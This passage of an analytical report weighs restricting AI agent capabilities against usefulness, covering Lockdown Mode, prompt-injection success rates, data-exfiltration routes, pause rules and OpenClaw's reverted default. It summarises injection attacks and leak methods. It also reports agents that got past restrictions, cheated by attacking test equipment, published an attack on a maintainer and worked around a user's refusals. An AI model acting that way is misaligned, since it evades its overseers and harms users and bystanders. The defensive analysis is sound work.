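Willison thinks the design looks very good. He considers outside communication the easiest of the three elements to restrict without making an agent far less useful, and he likes that the restrictions don't depend on another AI model that an attacker could fool. But he points out that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from determined data theft. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied in effect that losing functionality is worthwhile only for people at higher risk. Willison and Stuckey can both be right, because a default that a determined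 attacker could defeat may still suit someone with little worth stealing.

In managed workspaces, where administrators choose which apps stay on, OpenAI ranks app permissions as either high or medium risk. It advises against the high-risk actions. Allowing the email agent to send to any address is high risk because an outsider could see the result.

The medium-risk group contains three kinds of permission:

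- Write actions whose results only trusted people can see, such as saving a draft in the owner's mailbox.
- Read actions in trusted apps, such as searching old messages.
- Searches of an index that the administrator manages. These can avoid a live request to the outside service, but they can still expose sensitive information.

An administrator who followed this ranking would probably let the agent read mail and save drafts but not send anything, which is close to the advice based on the lethal trifecta.

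Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or OpenAI's use of conversations for training. It also doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a developer can turn on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT and still run a coding agent that reaches the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that data could still leak through apps that remain on, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques.

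OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day for people who don't use the mode. The labels mark a few features in ChatGPT, Codex and the company's Atlas browser. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer turns on network access, with an explanation of what will change and when such access is appropriate. The labeled features stay available, and users decide whether to turn them on.

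OpenAI will remove a label when it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". This condition includes no number or test, and OpenAI alone judges whether it is met. For outsiders to be able to check it, the condition would have to state how often attacks may succeed, by what kind of attacker, and how much harm is acceptable in return for the feature.

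### What live browsing might cost

A simple calculation shows how those quantities fit together. The figures are invented. Suppose a company's staff use an assistant with live browsing in 100,000 sessions a month. One session in 10,000 meets an injection, 1 per cent of those injections succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is:

100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × $50,000 = $5,000 a month

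If live browsing brings the company $20,000 a month, it is worth keeping. But if attackers plant ten times as many injections, the expected loss rises to $50,000, much more than browsing brings in.

The company could instead let the assistant browse saved pages. Suppose this keeps 60 per cent of the value and removes 95 per cent of the loss.

| Option | Monthly value | Net result if 1 session in 10,000 meets an injection | Net result if 1 in 1,000 does |
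|---|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | $20,000 | $15,000 | −$30,000 |
| Saved pages | $12,000 | $11,750 | $9,500 |
| No browsing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Live browsing is the best choice at the lower exposure and the worst at the higher one. Saved pages become the better choice when the expected loss from live browsing reaches about $8,400 a month, because the loss they prevent then equals the $8,000 of value the company gives up by using them. Exposure has to rise by only about 70 per cent for this to happen. The company therefore needs to know whether its exposure is nearer to one in 10,000 or one in 5,000, but it doesn't need an exact figure.

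Live browsing remains better than no browsing until exposure has quadrupled. If the company compared only those two options, it could keep live browsing long after saved pages had become the better choice.

The averages also don't show how losses would be spread over time. At the lower exposure, the company should expect one loss about every ten months, with roughly a 30 per cent chance of none in a whole year. Losses may also come in clusters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. A small firm that couldn't survive several losses at once has reason to restrict browsing earlier than the averages suggest. A firm whose customers would bear the cost also has reason to do so, if it counts their losses as well as its own.

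### How much a clean record proves

A company might prefer to turn browsing on and watch what happens. Suppose it runs 30,000 sessions, monitors all of them fully and finds no successful attack. If the sessions are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a successful attack, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

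*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000

At that rate, 100,000 monthly sessions would produce ten successful attacks and cost $500,000. The earlier estimate of $5,000 was based on one successful attack per million sessions. The clean record is compatible with both rates, so the company can't use it to decide whether to keep live browsing. To show with the same confidence that live browsing is better than saved pages, the company would need about 1.8 million clean sessions, or 18 months of normal use.

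Real records are weaker evidence than this. If the monitoring catches only half of the successful attacks, the upper limit doubles to one in 5,000. Sessions also aren't independent, because a technique that works once will probably work again. Attackers may adopt a new technique the day after the trial ends. And a record can look clean for months after an incident, since Anthropic didn't discover one from January until August.

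### What attack tests measure

Laboratories can measure the success rate of injections much faster than a deployer can, because they attack the agent deliberately. The table gives results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026. "Safeguards" here means extra software that inspects what the agent reads or does.

| Test | Conditions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 known attacks; no safeguards specific to injection | 0.1% at the first attempt; 1.0% within 15 attempts |
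| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 known attacks; safeguards on | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal test | Indirect attacks from an automated attacker | 0.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browsing | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% without safeguards; none with auto mode |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer's screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% with or without safeguards |
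| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% without safeguards; 2.05% with them |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | The same 40 scenarios | 56.87% without safeguards; 12.80% with them |

The security company Gray Swan tests AI models with a benchmark that covers coding, tool use and operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which attackers defeated 27 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The Gray Swan figures suggest that Fable 5.1 resists these known attacks better than Astra does, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the sets of attacks and the safeguards differ slightly.

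Without safeguards, the results for Fable 5.1 range from 0.07 to nearly 57 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the attackers used in the tests. A benchmark of known attacks measures resistance to what people have already tried, and Anthropic warns that it can give "a false sense of security". In the coding tests, an automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. A stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Even with safeguards on, the stronger version succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

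Anthropic regards that result as a stress test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a private company's internal agent but weaker for a widely used product, which attackers can buy and practise on.

The number of attempts matters too. VentureBeat describes results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. An attack success rate for a model therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

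The coding tests also showed, unexpectedly, that a safeguard against misuse had made injection easier. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a filter that passes suspected dangerous cyber security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64 per cent of the requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this, so deployers need results for the whole product.

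These rates can replace the invented 1 per cent in the browsing example. The expected monthly loss would be $1,050 at OpenAI's 0.21 per cent, $13,200 at Anthropic's 2.64 per cent for browsing without safeguards, and $64,000 at the stronger coding attacker's 12.80 per cent. Saved pages are the better choice above about 1.7 per cent, so these rates support opposite decisions, and the company's choice depends on which test best resembles its situation.

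They also don't account for how often an agent will encounter hostile text. A vendor can measure how a model responds to such text, but a deployer still has to estimate its own agent's exposure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the percentages in an earlier set of OpenAI results measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

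Willison describes a recent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attacks on three Claude models running auto mode failed. If the attacks were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. But the attacks used only 72 scenarios, and if those within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the upper limit is closer to 4 per cent.

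Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation. He has long argued that in security even 99 per cent is a failing grade, because attackers look for the remaining 1 per cent. In the browsing example, the company can't rely on the attackers' success rate staying fixed, because it will rise as they learn, until the vendor responds. A low measured rate is still a good reason to choose one model over another, or to allow browsing where little is at stake, but it is a poor reason to give an agent valuable data, untrusted text and a way to send messages all at once.

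The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card, which again covers prompt injection. A decision based on a success rate needs a date for rechecking that rate.

### Deciding the response in advance

A company can also leave a capability on and decide beforehand what will trigger a pause. OpenAI's August rules work this way. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false, and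 if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty is enough to stop a training run, which continues only if somebody can prove that nothing is wrong. Without a rule, a person who wants to stop an expensive run may feel obliged to prove there is a problem first. Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, and OpenAI accepted this before it knew which run would be affected.

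In November OpenAI added a rule that an order to halt must take effect within 35 seconds, which limits a different delay, the one between deciding to stop a run and the run stopping. In September a run had continued for two and a half hours after the automatic shutdown failed, which shows why OpenAI needed both rules. If the 30-minute limit applied to that alert, a person should have stopped the run about two hours earlier.

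Timed rules are too slow for some kinds of harm. The alert and investigation can take an hour in total, while an agent can leak a password in a second with a single web request. A 30-minute limit is useful against an agent that spends hours gaining access to other systems, but only a restriction already in place can stop a leak that fast.

OpenAI's guide for companies recommends similar preparation on a smaller scale. For every agent in regular use, a company should write down who responds to an incident, how they stop unsafe work and what they need before work can resume. It should then practise the response, for instance by simulating an attempt to send out sensitive data. Responders should remove "the narrowest risky capability" first, which preserves the useful work.

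For the email agent, that means turning off sending while leaving summaries on. If there is any sign that someone else has obtained the agent's access to the mail account, the owner would also have to revoke that access. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel the credentials it has already passed to another service, and cancelling credentials does not stop work in progress.

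A rule can also take effect because of what a model can do, before it has done anything wrong. According to Axios, OpenAI followed such a rule when it paused work on Astra in August. The company told reporters that the wider safeguards it announced that month were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune, although the breach had made them more urgent. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the critical threshold. If the company had waited for certainty, it would have run a model with critical capabilities for weeks under weaker controls.

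### What tests miss

One objection to deciding in advance is that some behaviour appears only in use. OpenAI staff had to stop using the company's long-running model after it got past restrictions, and it had shown problems that earlier tests did not reveal. Anthropic similarly admits in its September system card that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught its recent incidents. It adds that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

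Both companies have tried to bring their tests closer to real use. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also created a test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gives a model an extremely hard problem, and the model can cheat by attacking the surrounding test equipment. Astra never mounted a substantial attack, while Sol did so 55.4 per cent of the time.

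That is a large improvement, but OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in other settings. The test covers two planted targets. It was also a response to one incident, so it is best at finding closely similar ones. Replaying old cases, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, has the same limitation.

Agents can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5 per cent of the relevant cases under the standard policy on when to ask for confirmation. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But a company that considered only prompt injection would leave these mistakes out of its estimate.

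The objection applies most strongly to granting a capability because a model has passed its tests, and much less to removing one. An email agent that has no way to send data out can't leak the mailbox, whether through a prompt injection, a mistake or some behaviour nobody has seen yet. The person who sets the restriction has to identify the ways the agent could send data out, but doesn't have to predict why it might do so.

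Even identifying the routes by which data can leave is difficult. Claude's web-fetching tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into a new address. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, got around this restriction. The tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul used them to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said that it had already found the problem itself, and it removed the tool's ability to follow those links. The original restriction was sensible and set in advance, but it still took a demonstrated attack to expose the gap.

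### What an incident should change

People who decide after an incident have better evidence about one attack route and often little about the others. GitHub knew that Copilot's images could leak private code because Mayraz had shown it. But a restriction that follows a real attack comes too late for the first victim, and it may leave a similar route open. Lockdown Mode covers many routes, including some that no attacker may ever use, so its users give up features without knowing how much theft this prevents.

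A company that has made a risk assessment can use an incident to correct it. In the browsing example, suppose the company initially saw a 95 per cent chance that one session in 10,000 meets an injection and a 5 per cent chance that one in 1,000 does. Live browsing then has an expected loss of $7,250 a month and is slightly better than saved pages. Now suppose an attack succeeds in the first month. The probability of that was about 10 per cent at the lower exposure and 63 per cent at the higher one, so the company should raise its probability of the higher exposure to about 26 per cent. The expected loss rises to about $16,700 a month. After losses, live browsing is now worth about $3,300 a month, compared with $11,200 for saved pages, so the company should switch.

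A single incident justifies the change here because the original decision was close. If live browsing had been worth $100,000 a month, the company should have kept it on after the same incident, even though the incident would have been just as alarming. A researcher's proof of concept shows that an attack can succeed, which may raise the estimated success rate, but it is not evidence of how many attackers are trying. Without the earlier estimates, the company could not tell these cases apart and would probably respond to whichever incident alarmed it most.

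## What do users lose, and when do their objections reverse a decision?

In the browsing example, the company knew that live browsing was worth $20,000 a month. Vendors rarely have a figure like that, and may find out how much a tool matters only when they restrict it and users complain. This happened to OpenClaw in March 2026, when its developers restricted the tools that new users start with, then restored most of them five days later.

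### OpenClaw's five-day default

Version 2026.3.2 of OpenClaw, released on about 3 March, changed the default for new local installations. The setup program would now give them the messaging profile, which let an agent converse, send messages and consult its earlier sessions, but not open files or run commands. Until then the setup program had chosen no profile, and OpenClaw treats a missing profile as no restriction. OpenClaw (2026) listed the change in the release notes under "Breaking", the heading for changes that may disrupt existing habits.

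People had installed the program largely because it acted without supervision. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* recounts that one developer's agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while he slept. *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on the third-party help site CoClaw, collects public complaints from the first three days of the new default. Users said the agent was "dumb now" and "just chatting". When they asked it to inspect a file or fix some code, it explained how they could do so themselves.

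CoClaw expected experienced users to complain, change the setting and keep using the product. It was more concerned about newcomers, who might decide within ten minutes that the product could only chat, and never learn that a setting was the cause. It also described people introducing OpenClaw to colleagues who now had to start by explaining why it didn't work. These are one site's impressions of public threads, and it gave no count of how many users felt each way.

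### Did it affect existing users?

Accounts differ on who lost their tools. In *OpenClaw Tools Disabled After Update*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, zac says the update blocked every tool on every updated installation, but the release notes mention only new local installations. The post also lists messaging tools as blocked, although the messaging profile exists to provide them.

In the original code change, OpenClaw's setup program checked the user's configuration file for a profile and wrote in "messaging" only if it found none. Installing an update without running setup again should therefore have changed nothing. But existing users who had never chosen a profile would have gone from no restriction to the messaging profile if they ran setup again.

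This probably explains some existing users' complaints. CoClaw describes two reports on the project's issue tracker. In issue 34810, an agent suddenly lost its tools for reading and writing files and running commands. In issue 36968, a user asked for a file in the agent's own workspace and learned that the reading tool was unavailable. CoClaw's *OpenClaw only chats and won't use tools after update* (2026) attributes the problem to "some early-March install or onboarding paths", which fits the code. It adds that a separate fault, in which the model printed its tool calls as text instead of making them, looked much the same to users.

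However, a user writing on AgentPal lost the tools twice, both times after an update, and suspected that updates sometimes reset the configuration. This is a guess from one person who ran OpenClaw in several environments, and the release notes record no such reset. The default was for new installations, but it probably also affected some existing users who repeated the setup.

### Did a vulnerability prompt it?

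The DEV Community post also calls the new default a direct response to CVE-2026-25253, the stolen-token flaw that DepthFirst found in January. This is doubtful because OpenClaw released the fix on 30 January, about a month before the default changed, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The post describes the flaw as a prompt injection, but the University of Toronto explains that OpenClaw's control page trusted an address in a link and sent the user's token there.

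A narrower tool profile would also have been a poor fix, because an attacker with the token could switch off OpenClaw's safety settings, presumably including the profile.

OpenClaw's documentation gave a general reason for the default, which was that users should opt into broad access to files and commands. Neither the documentation nor the release note mentions a specific vulnerability, so the decision looks more like one based on a risk assessment than a response to an incident. However, the developers published no estimate of the harm the default would prevent or the work users would lose. The February security warnings may well have influenced them.

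### The reversal

On 8 March OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.3.7, which gave new local installations the coding profile instead, restoring the tools for files and commands. The restriction had appeared under "Breaking", but the reversal was one line in a long list of fixes, so an administrator who read only the prominent changes would have learned that the tools had been removed but not that they had been restored.

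The reversal was partial. According to OpenClaw's code change, new users would keep their file and command tools "without forcing the unrestricted `full` profile". A new agent in late March could therefore do much more than one set up during the five days when messaging was the default, but less than one from February, since the coding profile leaves out the messaging tools, for example.

| Installation | After 2026.3.2 | After 2026.3.7 |
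|---|---|---|
| New | Messaging | Coding |
| Existing, with a profile already chosen | No change | No change |
| Existing, no profile, updated only | No restriction | No restriction |
| Existing, no profile, setup run again | Messaging | Coding |
| First set up under 2026.3.2 | Messaging | Messaging, until the owner changes it |

The last row is explained by the code in version 2026.3.7, which preserves any existing profile and cannot distinguish one the owner chose from one the earlier setup program wrote. The reversal therefore did not help people who installed OpenClaw during those five days, including many who complained, unless they edited the setting themselves. CoClaw was still updating its repair instructions in June.

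The fix restored the tools that users had reported missing, within days of the reports, so the complaints most likely caused it, though the developers did not say so. In OpenClaw's *Onboard*, a contributor proposed an alternative to choosing one default for everybody, in which the setup program would ask each user to pick a profile. That would have told newcomers that the setting existed, which was what they most needed to know.

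### Two earlier reversals at Microsoft

Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and attackers have long used them to install malware. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Previously a user could enable a macro by clicking a button on a warning bar. Microsoft replaced the button with a link to an explanation because too many people had clicked it.

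In early July, when the macro block was already reaching ordinary customers, Microsoft began to withdraw it, citing feedback. Some administrators noticed before the company told them. Microsoft then said the withdrawal was temporary, while it made the change easier to use, and it resumed the block on 20 July. By then it had rewritten its instructions to explain how users could open a file they trusted and how administrators could exempt particular locations. The block itself was almost unchanged. The objections had shown that customers didn't know how to keep legitimate macros working, but they gave no evidence that macros from strangers were safe.

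Microsoft released Bing Chat to testers on 7 February 2023, and some of them soon published long conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or professed love. On 17 February the company limited users to five turns in a session and 50 a day, counting one question and its answer as a turn. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and said that most people found what they wanted within five turns.

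Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, saying that many users wanted longer chats back. It kept raising them over the following months. User demand was not evidence that the model had stopped becoming confused in long chats. But adding one turn at a time let Microsoft watch for trouble at each step, which was a reasonable way to respond to demand when nobody knew exactly how long a chat could run before the model became confused.

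In all three cases the vendor gave way within days or weeks of the complaints. Its next step depended on the reason for the restriction. Criminals were using macros against Office customers every day, so Microsoft had a strong reason to bring the block back. OpenClaw's developers could cite only a general risk, while users had specific complaints that the product no longer did its job. Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly since reversals are more likely to make the news than restrictions that survive criticism.

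### How much usefulness does a restriction cost?

Complaints show that a restriction hurts somebody, but not how much work it prevents. Researchers can measure the lost work by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the restriction.

The best-known measurement comes from CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work between two models:

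1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. The second model reads the untrusted material, such as an email, and extracts the facts that the program needs. It has no tools, so hostile text in the email cannot make it call one.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether a policy allows that data to go to that destination.

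On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an agent without them completed 84 per cent, so the protected agent completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. Some tasks are hard for such a design because the agent can't plan them in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, the model that writes the program can't write it without knowing what the email says.

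Later work tries to keep the separation while letting the agent adapt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a framework by Kravchenko and colleagues that lets an agent examine untrusted data in a temporary branch of its work. The branch returns a checked result in a fixed format, and the system then discards everything else the branch read. The main agent can use the result in its next decision without seeing the raw text.

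Seven points is an average over one set of tasks, and Sidik and Rokach lost only one point when they removed tools that a task didn't need. Neither figure would have predicted the reaction to OpenClaw's default, because the cost of removing a tool depends on how often a particular person needs it. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 per cent of whatever it has the tools for. The figures in this table are invented:

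| User | Requests that need files or commands | Completed before | Completed with messaging tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 60 in 100 | 80 | 32 |
| Office manager | 5 in 100 | 80 | 76 |

Under the same setting, the programmer loses 48 completed requests in 100 and the office manager loses four. If a vendor has one programmer for every nine office managers, the average loss is 8.4, which looks tolerable but matches neither group's loss. Microsoft's statement about Bing Chat has the same weakness. A five-turn limit could leave most people unaffected and still ruin the product for those who used it for long conversations.

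Users' estimates of what they lose can be wrong too. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers on projects they knew well, although the programmers believed they were working faster. Today's agents are far more capable, and in a more recent field study at Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues associated two coding agents with a lasting rise in completed code changes. But the earlier result shows why a sincere complaint about lost productivity shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the loss.

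### What practitioners will and won't allow

A vendor that wants to restrict tools without ruining its product could start with what users would choose to restrict. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others about the patterns they had found. The table shows how the 107 who answered the questions about permissions compared different requests from an agent.

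| Response | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | The agent runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | The access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| | They trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | An action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
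| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrative control of the computer | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

Deletion appears twice because people disagree about it. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the computer's main drive, said he preferred to do justified deletions himself. He also kept backups. The researchers conclude that people care as much about whether they can undo an action as about what type of action it is. They suggest that a permission request should state whether the user can reverse the action and how.

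Nearly all respondents are more comfortable with an agent that can only read, yet most would never let one read sensitive data or email. Read-only access is therefore safe only when the person has also decided what the agent may read.

OpenClaw's March default fit these preferences poorly. It removed the agent's ability to read files in its own workspace, one of the most limited and harmless requests an agent can make, but kept the messaging tools, which give an agent access to personal communications that most respondents would refuse it. A default that allowed reading within one folder and asked before running a command would have matched their answers much better. Not all OpenClaw users are software practitioners, but the two issue reports came from people who wanted those tools.

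Many respondents would welcome more restriction of the right kind. 56.1 per cent wanted finer control over what an agent can reach, and one wrote that confining agents to selected folders and tools would remove the need for constant attention. Another 22.4 per cent refuse to give blanket permission. But one interviewee complained that approving requests "defeats the point of being faster" because he had to click something every ten seconds.

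A refusal can also fail to show what the user meant. One interviewee rejected several requests while fixing a bug, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another method. He couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits he had tried to set. The researchers point out that users often want the agent to look for an alternative, such as a way to finish without a sensitive file. They recommend that vendors let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

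The study's limits matter for anyone setting a default. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The questions offered fixed answers, and the survey can't be used to compare users of different tools or organisations of different sizes. Most importantly, participants reported what they do, and nobody checked whether their answers matched their behaviour. People who say they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data may still approve a request for it when they are in a hurry or have already approved fifty others.

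An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also describe, suggests that this gap is real. 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote their own rules in advance, some approved or rejected each action, and others had an AI model review the actions. People's own rules blocked the least overreach, partly because people set most of the rules to "ask me". When asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions. User preferences are therefore good evidence of which restrictions people will tolerate, but poor evidence of which ones will protect them.

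### Objections that should change a decision

Every restriction on a useful tool produces complaints, so the number of complaints mostly measures how popular the tool was. A vendor deciding whether to reverse a restriction has to look at what the complaints contain.

Some objections are about work that the restriction blocks without making anyone safer. The OpenClaw user who couldn't get a workspace file read had such an objection, if the workspace held nothing private. Others show that a narrower restriction would give the same protection, or that people can't find the legitimate way around a block, as with Office macros. An objection may also show that the restriction affected the wrong people. If existing OpenClaw users lost their tools when they repeated the setup, that was a defect even if the new default was wise.

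The complaint "The agent is dumb now" contains none of this. It is evidence that the lost tools were valuable, so the vendor should raise its estimate of their value, but it doesn't change the likelihood or severity of an attack. In the browsing example, live browsing was the wrong choice at the higher exposure even though it was worth $20,000 a month. If the company had switched to saved pages, it would have received many complaints, and it would have been right to ignore them unless they showed that live browsing was worth at least $39,500 more than it had thought.

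With the higher exposure, live browsing has an expected loss of $50,000 a month and saved pages one of $2,500. If saved pages still provide $12,000 of value, live browsing is the better choice only if it is worth more than $59,500. A vendor could properly use popularity as evidence of that value, so users' objections matter to the extent that they make a figure above $59,500 believable. If the objections only prove that live browsing is worth $25,000 instead of $20,000, the restriction should stay.

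OpenClaw's developers found the default hard to defend because they had no published figures for its benefits or for what users lost. The complaints were detailed and public, while the benefit was protection against attacks that might never happen. Even a rough estimate would have given the developers something to weigh against the complaints, and might have led them to narrow the default instead of reversing it.

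### Losses that nobody reports

Users complain about a restriction only if they notice it and know where to complain. CoClaw's disappointed newcomers probably did neither. They tried the agent, found that it could only chat, and left, so the developers heard mainly from committed users who could have changed the setting themselves.

People who never installed the agent are even less likely to take part. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “openclaw”*, describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected a small code improvement from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him. Its profile had crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw, which suggests but doesn't prove that it ran on that software.

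Shambaugh had no setting to change, hadn't chosen the agent's tools, and could hardly report a fault to a vendor he couldn't identify. The same was true of the people who received hundreds of unwanted iMessages from someone else's agent, and of the police officers who received Claude's false tip. Some of UNU's cheerful stories also involve people who weren't using the agent. One OpenClaw user discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches, who presumably thought they were dealing with a human.

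Even a user's honest objection doesn't account for these people's losses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each month an agent's messaging tool is worth $50 to its owner but exposes the owner to an expected loss of $10 and strangers to an expected loss of $60. The owner is $40 better off with the tool and will sincerely object to losing it, although the owner and strangers together are $20 worse off.

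The March default did little for strangers in this position. It might have spared Shambaugh, because an agent without file and command tools would have found it harder to contribute code and publish an article. But it left new agents free to send messages, so it would not have helped the iMessage recipients. The profile mainly protected the owner's computer, and the argument that followed was between the developers and the owners. Shambaugh had an audience when he described what the agent had done to him, but someone who gets a strange message from an unknown number may never learn that an agent sent it.

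## How do disabled capabilities come back?

OpenClaw's developers deliberately restored its file and command tools in March 2026. A deliberate restoration has a date and someone accountable for it. Capability creep is the gradual return of a restricted capability through exceptions, new features or changed defaults, without a fresh decision. Creep may leave the tool just as available, but nobody has asked whether the original reason for the restriction still holds, and people who rely on the restriction may not know it has gone.

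### ChatGPT's browsing tool in 2023

OpenAI disabled ChatGPT's first browsing tool in the summer of 2023 and brought it back that autumn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began offering browsing more widely, as a test feature for paying subscribers, on 12 May and disabled it on 3 July. It did so because users who asked for the full text of a web page might get it. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the Internet again* adds that users had found they could get past publishers' paywalls. The fault gave publishers, rather than ChatGPT's users, reason to complain, and OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners".

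Browsing returned on 27 September, 86 days after OpenAI disabled it. Schwartz, in *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*, quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT now obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated programs may visit. ChatGPT also identified itself to each site, so the owner could recognise and refuse it. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT could no longer read the latest news from the New York Times, and that sites without a paywall could also block it.

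Publishers could now control which articles ChatGPT opened, but this only partly addressed the fault that OpenAI had described in July, which was that ChatGPT might reproduce a whole article. Blocking ChatGPT removed that risk, but publishers that wanted to appear in its answers still depended on how it handled requests for full text, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. The Decoder noticed the omission and guessed that OpenAI considered the paywall problem solved, or at least smaller, and did not want to discuss it while facing lawsuits.

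Browsing also returned gradually, as code execution at OpenAI and cyber evaluations at Anthropic did in 2026. Subscribers first had to turn browsing on in a menu of test features, a step OpenAI removed on 17 October.

### Exceptions that stay

People usually re-enable a disabled capability as an exception, to finish one task. In Codex, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, and both approvals expire automatically. OpenAI uses both options with its own staff. Claude Code also lets users write lasting rules that allow certain shell commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on how these rules build up.

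In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed every command that runs a general-purpose programming language such as Python. This gives the agent nearly the same access, because a Python program can also delete files or contact a server. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, fewer than two users in 100 had written only narrow rules. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

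Anthropic did not report why people had written their rules. Some were surely deliberate choices by people who work in a sandbox. But a rule somebody wrote for one afternoon's work looks the same in the settings file as a deliberate one, and both stay until somebody deletes them.

OpenAI builds these restrictions, and its own staff make the same exceptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the usual checks turned off.

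Even a vendor's clean-up may leave old exceptions in place. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest exceptions because they would let commands skip its automated review. It does not delete them, so they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### New features and the old image leak

Microsoft stopped image leaks in Bing Chat in May 2023, but researchers then kept finding similar leaks in other Copilot products. The table includes EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* classes as image leaks. It leaves out Reprompt, which sent data out by another route.

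| Date | Product | What sent the data out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed May 2023 | Bing Chat | An image in the answer |
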